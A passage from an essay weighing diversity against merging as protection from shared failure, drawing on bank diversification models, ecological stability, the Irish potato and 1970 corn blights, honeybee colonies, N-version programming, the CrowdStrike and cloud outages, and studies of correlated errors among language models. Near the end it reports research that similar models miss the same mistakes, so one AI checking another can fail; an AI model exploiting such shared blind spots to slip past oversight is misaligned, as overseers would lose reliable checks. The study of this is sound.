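The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many units there are. When the correlation is 0.5, going from 100 experts to 1,000 adds almost nothing, but ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 would do better than either group. Negative correlation helps even more. If wet years tend to be cloudy, a hydroelectric station and a solar station may each do well when the other does badly, so the pair can be steadier than two independent stations.

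This supports premise 2, but the effective number can be misleading about disasters. In the epidemic example, the chance of losing everything is 1%, the same as for two independent regions with a 10% risk each. But the correlation between the ruin of any two regions is only about 0.08, and the effective number of regions is still 5.7, so an analyst who looked only at that number might think the civilization had kept more than half of its protection. Variance mostly reflects ordinary ups and downs, and a rare cause that destroys everything may hardly affect it.

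Portfolio theory doesn't always favour diversity either. Markowitz allowed that one security might have such a high return and such a low variance that the best portfolio would contain nothing else, though he thought this would be rare. Someone who wants to give all decisions to one very capable mind could argue that the mind is such a case, but would have to show that it is safer as well as better on average.

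### When everyone diversifies in the same way

A single unit can also be diverse inside, as a bank is when it lends to both farmers and shipping companies. This makes the bank safer, but if every bank holds the same mixture of loans, they all face the same risks. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification can then make a crisis of the whole system more likely, even while it makes each bank less likely to fail.

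His model has two banks, one holding only farm loans and the other only shipping loans. Each kind of loan brings in an amount that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, independently of the other. A bank fails if it earns 10 or less, so each bank has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If the banks exchange half of their loans, both hold the same mixture. Each bank's chance of failing then drops to 2%, according to the formulas that Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020) derived for the model in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* But the banks now always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2%.

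Suppose farm loans bring in 5 and shipping loans 40. If each bank held only one kind of loan, the farm bank would fail, but with mixed loans both banks earn 22.5 and survive. If farm loans bring in 2 and shipping loans 15, only the farm bank would fail without mixing, but with mixed loans both banks earn 8.5 and fail. Exchanging loans therefore protects a bank from moderate losses but spreads the worst losses to the other bank.

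A full merger has the same effect. If the two banks became one, with twice the loans and twice the threshold, the merged bank would have a 2% chance of failing. In this model, merging improves safety, a benefit the example of the ten regions left out, but it also doubles the chance that no bank survives.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse losing both banks is than losing one. The table uses the same formulas and sets the loss from one failure at 1.

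| Share of loans exchanged | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail | Expected cost if losing both costs 2 | Expected cost if losing both costs 10 | Expected cost if losing both costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.18 |
| 20% | 3.1% | 1.25% | 0.06 | 0.16 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

If losing both banks is only twice as bad as losing one, they should mix their loans completely by exchanging half. If it is ten times as bad, exchanging a fifth is better than exchanging half, because it gives each bank most of the safety and adds little to the risk that both fail together. If it is a hundred times as bad, keeping the banks separate is the best of the three options. Wagner reached the same conclusion more generally, finding that full diversification is no longer best when a system-wide crisis has extra costs, and that the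 best amount may be very small.

In *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Nicholas Beale and colleagues studied the same conflict with more banks and more kinds of assets. A bank in their model fails if its losses pass a threshold, and the cost to society when k banks fail is k raised to a power s. Ten failures are therefore ten times as bad as one if s is 1, and a hundred times as bad if s is 2. When s is 1, what is safest for each bank is also best for society. As s rises, society does better when banks still spread their risks but do so in different ways. The regulator's dilemma is that a bank that moves away from its safest mix of assets takes on more risk, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

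The same dilemma arises outside banking. If each of the ten regions got its electricity from the same mixture of wind, rivers and gas, each would have fewer blackouts than a region with only one source. But a dry, windless winter with a gas shortage could black out all ten. If the regions used different mixtures, some would probably have power to share. Similarly, a government that consults five different advisers is better protected against mistakes than one that consults only one, but if every government consults the same five, all the governments may make the same mistake.

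Private interest may preserve some variety. Investors who have to sell when everyone else is selling get poor prices, as many did in the 2008–2009 crisis. Wagner (2011), in *Systemic liquidation risk and the diversity-diversification trade-off*, showed that this gives investors a reason to hold different portfolios, even if they lose some of the benefits of diversification. In *Systemic Portfolio Diversification* (Capponi and Weber, 2019), banks also gain by reducing the overlap between their portfolios, and the incentive is stronger when they differ more in how much they have borrowed.

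Relying on this incentive would be risky, however. Haldane and May wrote in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that in the years before the crisis, financial firms developed increasingly elaborate products to raise their own returns at seemingly little risk, and almost nobody considered the effect on the system as a whole. The incentive also depends on surviving to buy when others must sell. A region that stayed different in order to survive a worldwide collapse would gain little from its neighbours' ruin, and its caution would put it at a disadvantage in every ordinary year.

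Cadenas and colleagues accepted Wagner's calculation but objected to the conclusion. Banks and regulators commonly measure risk by "value at risk", the loss that a bank will exceed only with a small chosen probability, such as 1%. They found that, by this measure, diversification usually lowers the risk of each bank in the model and can also lower the risk of the system, so a regulator would have reason to encourage it.

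To measure the system's risk, however, they added the two banks' positions together, which treats one bank's surplus as if it could cover the other's shortfall. They calculated a 2% chance of a combined loss whether the banks keep their loans separate or exchange equal shares. The sum is the right measure for someone who owns both banks and can move money between them, but it doesn't show whether at least one bank stays open, because one surviving bank and one failed bank can have the same total as two failed banks. The chance of joint failure is therefore a more informative measure of resilience.

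### Where the comparison with investment breaks down

The formulas require a value for ρ. Markowitz assumed that investors already had beliefs about returns and correlations, and that these beliefs stayed the same over time. He suggested using past figures, corrected by the judgement of practical people, as a starting point.

There is hardly any past data on the ruin of civilizations. Even nuclear engineers, who have decades of records from many similar reactors, have trouble estimating the risk of common-cause failures, which Ma and colleagues warned have become so rare that the usual methods may no longer give meaningful estimates. In the example of the ten regions, almost all the risk of total loss comes from the 1% chance of a shared cause, which is a made-up number. If it were 0.01%, separation would look a hundred times safer. Any estimate of how safe a divided world would be therefore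 depends mostly on a guess about how likely shared causes are.

Correlations also tend to rise in a crisis, when people most need units to fail independently. Banks that seem to have little in common in a good year may all need cash in the same week. Each sells what it can, and the falling prices weaken even banks that had made no bad loans. If the correlation among 100 units goes from 0.1 to 0.5, their effective number falls from about nine to two. Outside finance, ten regions might also each plan to borrow doctors from a neighbour during an epidemic, then find that their neighbours need to borrow too.

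In a portfolio, gains can offset losses, so an investor who loses £1,000 on a railway and gains £1,000 on a mine is no worse off. But a double harvest in one region doesn't make up for the death of everyone in another, and losing the last region is worse than losing the first. Averages and variances don't reflect this unless the analyst adds an extra penalty for losing many units at once, as Beale and colleagues did.

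The investor also has a life outside the portfolio, with a home, perhaps a salary, and the chance to start again with other shares if every railway share becomes worthless. People in the ten regions have nowhere else to go if all ten fail. They also have no manager who can sell a region that is doing badly and buy a better one, unless they create an authority over all ten, and that authority could become a shared cause of failure.

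## What ecology and farming show

Historians have few ruined civilizations to compare, but ecologists and farmers have seen many populations of plants and animals collapse or recover. In 1958 the ecologist Charles Elton proposed that communities with more species fluctuate less and resist invaders better. Mathematical work in the early 1970s seemed to show the opposite. Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, recalled that for the next two decades many ecologists thought diversity had little to do with stability. The two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by "stability", which has as many meanings in ecology as "resilience" does elsewhere.

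### May's result

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, studied a model community in which species affect one another at random. Each species on its own would return to its usual numbers after a small disturbance. May then added random links, some helpful and some harmful, and asked whether the whole community would still settle down. The Allesina Lab, a research group in theoretical ecology, gives his answer in its usual modern form. A large community of this kind is almost certainly stable if

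σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

S is the number of species. C is the connectance, the chance that one species directly affects another. σ is the typical strength of those effects (strictly, their standard deviation), on a scale where each species' own tendency to return to normal has a strength of 1. "Stable" here means, in Holling's narrower sense, that the system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance.

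For example, if a community has 100 species and each has a 10% chance of affecting any other, SC is 10, so σ must stay below about 0.32. With 1,000 species and the same 10% chance, σ must stay below 0.1. But SC is also roughly the number of species that directly affect each one. If that number stays at ten, the limit on σ stays the same however large the community grows.

The arrangement of the links also matters. May used earlier computer results to compare communities of 12 species with the same number of links on average. Almost none were stable when the links ran at random through the whole community, but 35% were stable when the links ran only within three separate groups of four species.

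This result could support either side of the argument about merging. Merging should help stability by reducing the number of separate parts, but it should also hurt stability by making the remaining links stronger and denser. May and Haldane later applied ecological ideas to banks, where the danger came from how tightly the banks depended on one another.

Real ecosystems don't always fit May's model. Rainforests have many strongly linked species and tend to be stable, while the sparser communities of the Arctic often have large population swings and extinctions. Some ecologists attributed this to real communities not being random. But *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) showed that even in random systems, stability can rise with size and with the strength of the links. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026), which reuses the title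 of May's paper, also rejects his broad conclusion. May's inequality is correct for his model, but it doesn't show that large, complex systems are unstable in general.

### Steady totals and unsteady species

May had suggested in the "Afterthoughts" to his 1973 book that a whole ecosystem might be steadier than the species in it, but other ecologists overlooked the remark, according to Tilman. A meadow can produce about the same amount of hay every year even if clover does well one summer and grass the next. A farmer feeding cows would call the meadow stable, although it isn't by May's definition.

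Tilman's group tested this at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. They first followed 207 grassland plots where different amounts of nitrogen fertilizer had left different numbers of species. During a severe drought in 1988, the plots with more species lost less of their plant growth. Critics objected that the researchers had changed diversity only indirectly, so something else about the plots might explain the difference.

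A second experiment removed most of that doubt. Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, reported on 168 plots, each nine metres square, sown with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species drawn at random from a list of 18. They weeded out other species, and cut and weighed samples of the plants every August for ten years. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over that time. The researchers measured stability as a plot's average growth divided by the standard deviation of its growth from year to year. The plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than those with one, but the individual species in them were less stable.

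Simple arithmetic can produce both results at once. Suppose a species has average abundance m and a year-to-year variance of c × mᶻ, where c and z are constants. If N species that vary independently replace it, each with abundance m/N, their variances add up to N × c(m/N)ᶻ, which is the old variance multiplied by N¹⁻ᶻ. Stability is the mean divided by the square root of the variance, so the stability of the total changes by a factor of N⁽ᶻ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² and the stability of each species by a factor of N⁽ᶻ⁻²⁾ᐟ².

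Tilman and colleagues estimated z at 1.6. With 16 species, the formulas then predict that the total will be 2.3 times as stable as a single species growing alone, while each species will be only 0.57 times as stable. The measured gain in the total's stability was smaller, at 70%, presumably because real species are not equally common and don't vary independently. The mixed plots also had 180% more plant matter than the single-species plots in the second half of the experiment, which made their variation smaller relative to their total. The researchers found no sign that species in plots with more species did more to make up for one another's bad years.

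But diversity does not help against every shock. *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* cites work in which plant communities with more species resisted an experimental drought less well. Microbial communities with more species resisted warming less well but were steadier over time. One possible reason is that the fastest-growing species may also tolerate hardship worst, so a species-rich, productive community has more to lose. The grassland results are good evidence that diversity smooths out ordinary good and bad years, but weaker evidence about a single severe shock, which is what people who worry about civilization mostly have in mind.

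### Different reactions to the same shock

In 1999 the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau set out the insurance hypothesis, a more exact version of the idea that variety protects a community. In their model, conditions fluctuate and different species do well at different times. *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes* distinguishes two benefits of this variety. A buffering effect makes the community's output vary less, because some species rise as others fall. A performance-enhancing effect raises the average output, because whichever species suits the current conditions comes to dominate.

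Both effects need what ecologists call response diversity, which means that species doing the same job react differently to the same change. Ten kinds of bee may all pollinate an orchard, but if a late frost kills all ten, the orchard is no better off than with one. In *Response diversity is a major driver of temporal stability*, Danet, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) simulated food webs and found that adding species made a web more stable only when the species responded differently to the environment.

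A recent experiment shows a drawback of this insurance. Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026), in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, used field records to work out how 96 grassland species respond to heavier farming. Of these, 47 did better, 39 did worse and ten had no consistent trend. They then cut square-metre pieces of turf from 39 German grasslands, divided each piece into quarters, and changed how often they mowed the quarters and whether they fertilized them. Two years later they compared how green the turf was, as a measure of how well it was working, and which species remained.

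Where the species had reacted in more varied ways, the greenness changed less. But these communities also tended to lose species without replacing them, because the species that did well took over from those that did badly. Such a community can keep functioning after one shock but have fewer kinds of plant left for the next, which may favour the ones it has lost. Communities with little response diversity lost species too, but new ones arrived from outside to replace them. A single mind that covered a whole civilization would have no outside source of replacements.

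### Hundreds of salmon populations

Variety within one species can also act as insurance. The sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska belong to several hundred populations, because each fish returns to spawn in the river or lake where it was born. Daniel Schindler and his colleagues analysed five decades of counts, ages and return times, according to Scientific American. A dry summer that harms fish in shallow streams may have little effect on those that spawn in lakes, and fish born in the same year don't all return in the same year.

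In results published in 2010, the team estimated that a single uniform population would make yearly returns 2.2 times as variable and force managers to close the fishery about ten times as often. These figures come from a statistical comparison, since nobody could turn the real bay into one population. They are still unusually useful because they quantify the benefit of a kind of variety that a count of species would miss.

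Populations can lose this protection even while they remain separate. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) compared salmon in Alaska's Bristol Bay with those in the heavily altered Snake River basin in the north-western United States. Over 40 years, more than 90% of the Snake River's Chinook salmon populations came to rise and fall more closely together, while the Alaskan populations showed no such general change. Counting the Snake River populations would have revealed little of this loss of independence. Hatchery breeding increased there over the same period and may be part of the cause, though the comparison can't prove it.

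### The Irish potato blight

In the early 1840s, about three million of Ireland's roughly eight million people lived mainly on potatoes. Many of the poor grew the Lumper, a variety that gave heavy crops even on thin, wet soil, so a family could live on very little land. Farmers grow potatoes by planting tubers from the last harvest, so all Lumpers were clones.

*Phytophthora infestans*, a water mould that rots both leaves and tubers, reached Europe from the Americas by 1845. Its spores spread quickly in cool, wet weather, and the Lumper potato had almost no resistance. Ireland lost roughly a third of its potatoes in 1845 and at least three-quarters in 1846. The blight was mild in 1847, but the harvest was small because hungry families had eaten the tubers they had saved for planting. The blight came back in 1848. About a million people died and at least another million emigrated within a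 few years.

The uniformity of the Lumper potato explains only part of the Irish famine. In 1845 the blight destroyed an even larger share of the crop in Belgium, where farmers grew other varieties, because hardly any potato in Europe could resist it. Far fewer people died in Belgium, partly because Belgians had a wider range of other food than the Irish did.

Government decisions made recovery harder. Ireland continued to export food during the famine, and many people had no money to buy what remained. In the summer of 1847 public soup kitchens fed about three million people a day, which shows how much a central authority could do. But the government closed them that autumn and left relief to local taxes that the poorest districts couldn't pay.

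Nearly everything that replaced the lost crop came from elsewhere. Merchants and the government imported American maize. Later in the century, Irish farmers planted the Champion, a partly resistant potato from Scotland, and French growers developed a copper spray that held back the mould. Twentieth-century breeders took resistance genes from a wild potato in Mexico, although new strains of the mould soon overcame many of them.

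### The corn blight of 1970

In 1970, American farmers planted many different corn hybrids from competing companies, so the crop looked varied. To make hybrid seed, a company grows two lines side by side and stops one from pollinating itself, which once meant paying thousands of workers to pull off its tassels. In the 1950s, companies began using a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which made a plant's pollen sterile and saved them most of that work. A plant inherits the trait from its mother regardless of its other genes, and by 1970 about 85% of American corn had it.

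The trait also made corn extremely vulnerable to one strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The strain produces a toxin that damages mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, but only in plants with Texas cytoplasm. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that such corn suffered badly from the blight, but American breeders saw no such problem in their own fields and kept using it. In 1970 the new strain spread north from Florida in warm, wet weather and reached the Corn Belt by summer. The country lost about 15% of its harvest, worth around a billion dollars, and some southern farmers lost nearly everything.

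Recovery took about two years. The companies still had corn without the trait, partly because breeders had to keep a fertile version of each sterile line to pollinate it. Over the winter, the companies grew extra seed in places such as Hawaii, the Caribbean and South America, and they went back to hiring people to pull tassels. There wasn't enough safe seed for every farm in 1971, but the weather was less favourable to the fungus, and by 1972 there was enough.

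Ireland depended on one variety and had no resistant stock nearby. American farmers grew many varieties that shared one flaw, but there was a reserve of seed without it, and most people had other food. The American situation was much less dangerous, although both crops were monocultures in the sense that their plants shared a vulnerability to disease.

### Why uniformity can win

Each farmer had good reason to plant the vulnerable corn. The seed was cheap, and the plants yielded well, ripened together and suited machines. A farmer who planted a resistant variety instead would have given up some of these advantages for a benefit shared with the neighbours, because a resistant field slows the spread of spores. The banks that Beale and colleagues studied faced the same dilemma.

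The whole country may have gained from uniformity too. Even in the blight year of 1970, American corn yielded about 72 bushels an acre, three times the roughly 24 that the older, more varied crop averaged in the 1930s. Fertilizer and machinery account for much of that rise, so the comparison overstates the hybrids' contribution. Still, someone who cares about the total amount of food could reasonably accept an occasional 15% loss in return for higher yields. That tradeoff would be harder to accept if the blight had destroyed the whole crop in a country with nothing else to eat.

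Some clones survive for a very long time without help from breeders. Pando, an aspen clone in Utah, has about 47,000 stems growing from one root system and is at least thousands of years old. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, a single seagrass plant has spread over about 180 kilometres in roughly 4,500 years, through water that varies widely in temperature and saltiness. So genetic uniformity doesn't guarantee that a clone will die out early, and one flexible kind of organism can sometimes cope with conditions that would seem to require several kinds.

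However, people notice the ancient clones and not the ones that died young, so these examples can't show how risky it is to be a clone. And if Pando died, plenty of other aspens would remain. A clone that had replaced every other tree in North America would be a closer comparison with a merged civilization.

Evolution provides a stronger argument for merging. Every plant and animal descends from cells that once lived alone. Before that, one cell took in a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called such changes major transitions, in which units that could once reproduce independently can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The success of these larger wholes, which include all trees, fish and people, is evidence against the view that giving up independence must end badly.

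Part of the reason is that an animal's body usually grows from one fertilized egg, so its cells share almost all their genes and have little to gain by competing. When a cell multiplies at the body's expense, the result may be cancer. But the cells still specialize, and immune cells shuffle some of their genes so that different cells recognize different germs. No one can predict which germ will come next, so a body prepared for only one would soon die.

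Every body also dies, and life continues because there are many others. Lions have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, although no lion lives for more than a few decades. The transitions show that merging can produce very capable wholes while many of those wholes remain separate from each other. None of the transitions merged all life into one organism, and single-celled life never went away. Failed mergers have probably left little trace.

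### Bees with many fathers

A honeybee colony, the usual example of a superorganism, is genetically diverse. *Characterization of the Active Microbiotas Associated with Honey Bees* reports that a queen mates with 12 males on average and as many as 44, so most of the workers in a hive are half-sisters.

This variety helps control the nest's temperature. Bee larvae and pupae need to stay at about 32–36 °C (Stabentheiner, Kovac and colleagues, 2021, *Coping with the cold and fighting the heat*). When the nest gets too hot, workers fan their wings to draw in cooler air, and their genes influence the temperature at which each one begins. If every worker began at the same temperature, none would fan until the nest reached it, and then all of them would start and might cool the nest too far. With different thresholds, a few bees begin early and more join in as the heat rises.

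*Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) compared colonies whose workers had several fathers with colonies whose workers had only one. The temperature around the brood tended to be steadier in the mixed colonies, partly because their workers didn't all respond at the same time. In a 2007 experiment by Heather Mattila and Thomas Seeley, described in National Geographic's *Genetic diversity gives honeybees an edge*, colonies with 15 fathers also collected more food and survived the winter better than colonies with one.

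Variety also gives some protection against parasites. For *How Many Mates Are Enough?*, Hagan and Delaplane (2020) artificially inseminated queens with semen from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 males and followed their colonies. *How Many Mates Is Enough?* (Hagan, 2020) reports that the colonies with more fathers had fewer *Varroa* mites, which are among the most harmful parasites of honeybees. Because the researchers set the number of males per queen, these results are better evidence of cause than a survey of wild hives would be.

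*Does Patriline Composition Change over a Honey Bee Queen's Lifetime?* notes that biologists think the close societies of bees, ants and wasps began when queens mated with only one male. Mating with many males came later, after workers had lost the ability to develop into full queens. Close kinship may have been necessary to unite the colony at first, and the colony could tolerate more variety once workers could no longer easily leave. A merged mind might also start out uniform and become more varied, but only if something made variety useful, as disease and weather did for bees.

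The bees are good evidence against the claim in premise 3 that uniting always makes the parts more alike. They also suggest a kind of variety that a merged mind could easily keep, because the workers differ much more in when they act than in what they are trying to achieve. Shulman's superorganism of copied minds would start out closer to a colony with one father, or even less varied. Still, a bear can destroy a varied hive as easily as a uniform one, and the other hives nearby keep the bees from dying out.

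### From crops to minds

The number of minds in a group, like the number of varieties of a crop, is a poor measure of safety. A thousand advisers with different names and specialities may all believe the same forged report, just as all those brands of corn had the same weakness. Judging how safe a group of minds is therefore requires testing how its members respond to particular shocks.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to foresight. A potato crop cannot adapt to a blight in Belgium before the spores arrive. A thinking system might look for its own weaknesses, rehearse disasters that have never happened, and keep some unpopular ways of thinking in reserve, as a seed bank keeps varieties that nobody plants. It could also repair itself much faster. Seed companies needed two growing seasons to replace a bad trait, but linked minds might share a correction within an hour, through the same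 links that spread the mistake.

But people could have foreseen the danger in 1970 too. Farmers, breeders and plant scientists kept the trait because it saved money every year and the danger seemed remote, even though some of them had read the warning that came from the Philippines nine years earlier. A merged mind would face the same temptation to drop any parts of itself that didn't seem useful.

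The breeders had another advantage that a merged mind might lack. The fungus didn't affect their judgement, so they could study the diseased plants, find what they had in common and choose a replacement. A mind with a flaw in how it weighs evidence has to use that same flawed judgement to look for the flaw.

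## Computer systems and AI models that fail together

Some software engineers have deliberately produced different versions of one program so that the versions would not share an unnoticed flaw, as the seed companies' many hybrids did in 1970. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs.

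### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students could consult any source but could not discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

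They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted 28th program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and sometimes eight failed at once.

Voting would still have helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. In a random set of three programs, two or more would have failed on the same input only about 37 times on average. If the failures had been independent, that number would have been about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk more than thirtyfold.

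The students had not copied each other, but when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had caused the most trouble, their answers were "surprisingly similar". For example, some students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers.

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a general explanation. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x, and let p be the average of θ(x) over all inputs. If two people write programs separately, the chance that both programs fail on input x is θ(x)². The average of this over all inputs is

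Chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, and that a new program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they fail together on one in 10,000.

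Giving the programmers different methods might change this, but keeping them further apart would not. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for another, programs written with the two methods can fail together even less often than independent programs would. The same reasoning applies to governments. Twenty governments that never consult each other may all react too late to an epidemic because people everywhere find exponential growth hard to grasp.

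The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, because most of the students had only a few months' work experience and they all solved the same problem in the same programming language. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, describing it as a test of only one aspect of the method, statistical independence.

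A second version of a program can also warn of errors. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red whenever the programs disagreed. This works well because a train can safely stop. A health ministry with two conflicting forecasts of an epidemic has no equally safe way to wait. Neither the railway nor the ministry gets a warning when both versions make the same mistake.

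### The CrowdStrike failure

Most organizations have only one version of each program they depend on. Thousands of them used Falcon, a security program made by CrowdStrike, when an update to it on 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can monitor everything on the computer, but one error can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new attack methods. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash.

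In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of description with 21 fields, but the code that filled in the fields supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first, because all the early files allowed any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never read it. A description sent out on 19 July required a particular value there. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list into other memory and crashed Windows.

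CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught the mismatch. But its automated tests and stress test also allowed any value in the 21st field, and the program that approved new files checked them as if Falcon would receive 21 values. These redundant checks all missed the same mistake because none of them tested a file that required a specific 21st value when Falcon hadn't received one.

CrowdStrike also released the file to all its customers without testing it on a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers kept crashing on restart before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and they often needed a separate key for each computer with an encrypted disk. Many systems were working again within hours, but Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over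 five days. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

Linked minds, too, could share a correction quickly only if they could still receive it after the mistake. In 2024 recovery depended on people and machines that the faulty file could not harm. Technicians could look up instructions on their phones, and the file did not crash Falcon customers' Mac and Linux computers.

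Updating everyone at once protected all customers from a new attack on the same day. CrowdStrike now releases each update in stages and lets customers choose when to receive it. A customer who waits is safer from a faulty update but exposed to new attacks for longer. Waiting also works only if other customers install the update first and discover any faults.

### Outages at cloud companies

Many companies now run their software on computers rented from a few cloud providers. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, payment apps, games and messaging services in many countries for much of the day.

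The fault arose because Amazon ran three independent copies of the program that updates the network address of one of its main databases. The extra copies were there so that updates could continue if one failed. Other programs look up this address to find the database. One copy fell far behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one just as another copy was deleting old sets, which left the database with no address. Engineers had to restore the address by hand. They did so in under three hours, but services that relied on the database took much longer to recover. A single copy could not have caused this conflict, but updates would have stopped if it failed.

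On 18 November 2025 a similar accident happened at Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of about a fifth of all websites. A database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize automated visitors, and the program that read the file crashed because it was too big. Cloudflare sends new copies of the file to its whole network every few minutes, so the fault spread around the world. Many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, AI services from rival companies, although neither model had a fault.

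A run of outages does not always have a shared cause. In *Outage Chaos*, a November 2026 article for the digital rights group EFF, Mir (2026) listed recent failures at Microsoft, Apple, banks, courts and airlines, and blamed the damage from such failures on overreliance on a few cloud companies. In *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) suspected that AI was partly responsible for that month's problems, but he had to correct his list of outages because a failure at the railway company Amtrak turned out to be a separate issue. If large companies have outages often enough, several will sometimes happen in the same week by chance.

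### Three layers of sharing

Two AI products with different names may run on the same infrastructure, such as a cloud provider or power grid. The Cloudflare outage was a failure of shared infrastructure. The products may also use the same model, which the sellers have adapted and renamed. Even different models may be trained on the same data or process the same news.

Applications from separate suppliers may depend on the same underlying models or cloud services, according to Business Quarter's report on the Zurich and St. Gallen study. Buying from a second supplier may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

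Suppose a bank already uses one AI product to decide which companies to lend to, and buys a second one as a check.

| The second product | If the first product's cloud provider fails | If the first model has a flaw | If a false report about a borrower spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same cloud | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Same model, different cloud | Protection | No protection | No protection |
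| Different model, same cloud | No protection | Some protection | Little protection |
| Different model, different cloud | Protection | Some protection | Little protection |
| Different model and cloud, and its own sources of information | Protection | Some protection | Some protection |

The bank can ask the suppliers which cloud each product uses. But the suppliers may not know how much the two models' flaws overlap, so the bank would have to give both models the same cases and see whether they made the same mistakes.

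### Do different models make different mistakes?

Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions of a program. Language models have made it much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the idea again. How much safety this adds depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same architecture, or basic design, tended to agree more.

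Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem for companies that use one AI model to check another's work. If both models make the same mistake about how a drug interacts with alcohol, the checking model will approve the other's bad advice.

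However, models may also give the same wrong answers because some questions are hard, just as the students' programs failed together on hard inputs. Zinner's *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026) examined results on 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models was 0.498, where 0 is the level expected by chance. After Zinner adjusted for each question's difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero. In a newer test of ten AI services, a small correlation remained between models from different families. Zinner's study is weaker evidence than the other two, because one person and a bot produced it for a small website, but it raises an important objection to them.

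The objection has limits too. A user who consults two models gets the same wrong answer whether the question was hard or the models had learned the same falsehood. This kind of adjustment also estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own results. If every model had learned the same error from a textbook, they would all fail the questions it affected, and the adjustment would treat those questions as hard. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to put the same questions to people, or to models trained on different material.

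The right remedy depends on why the models fail together. If the problem is hard for everyone, a government gains little by replacing one of its models with a human committee, and should make plans that can tolerate a mistake. The committee could be very valuable if the models share an error that people don't make.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 568 questions about real events from the forecasting website Metaculus. The answers were already known. A model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models were in effect "a single oracle with noise".

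That number exaggerates how similarly the models reasoned. The outcome is part of both errors, so it pushes them in the same direction. Suppose that half of the events happen, which gives the outcomes a variance of 0.25, and that two forecasters give unrelated random probabilities with a variance of 0.04. The covariance of their errors is 0.25 and the variance of each error is 0.29, so the correlation is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than the correlation for the three models. A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

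Spiro also asked whether people had picked up the models' errors. For 179 questions, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with its forecasts from February 2023 or later. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' predictions. But they had also moved towards the truth, and once he allowed for that, he found no clear influence from the models.

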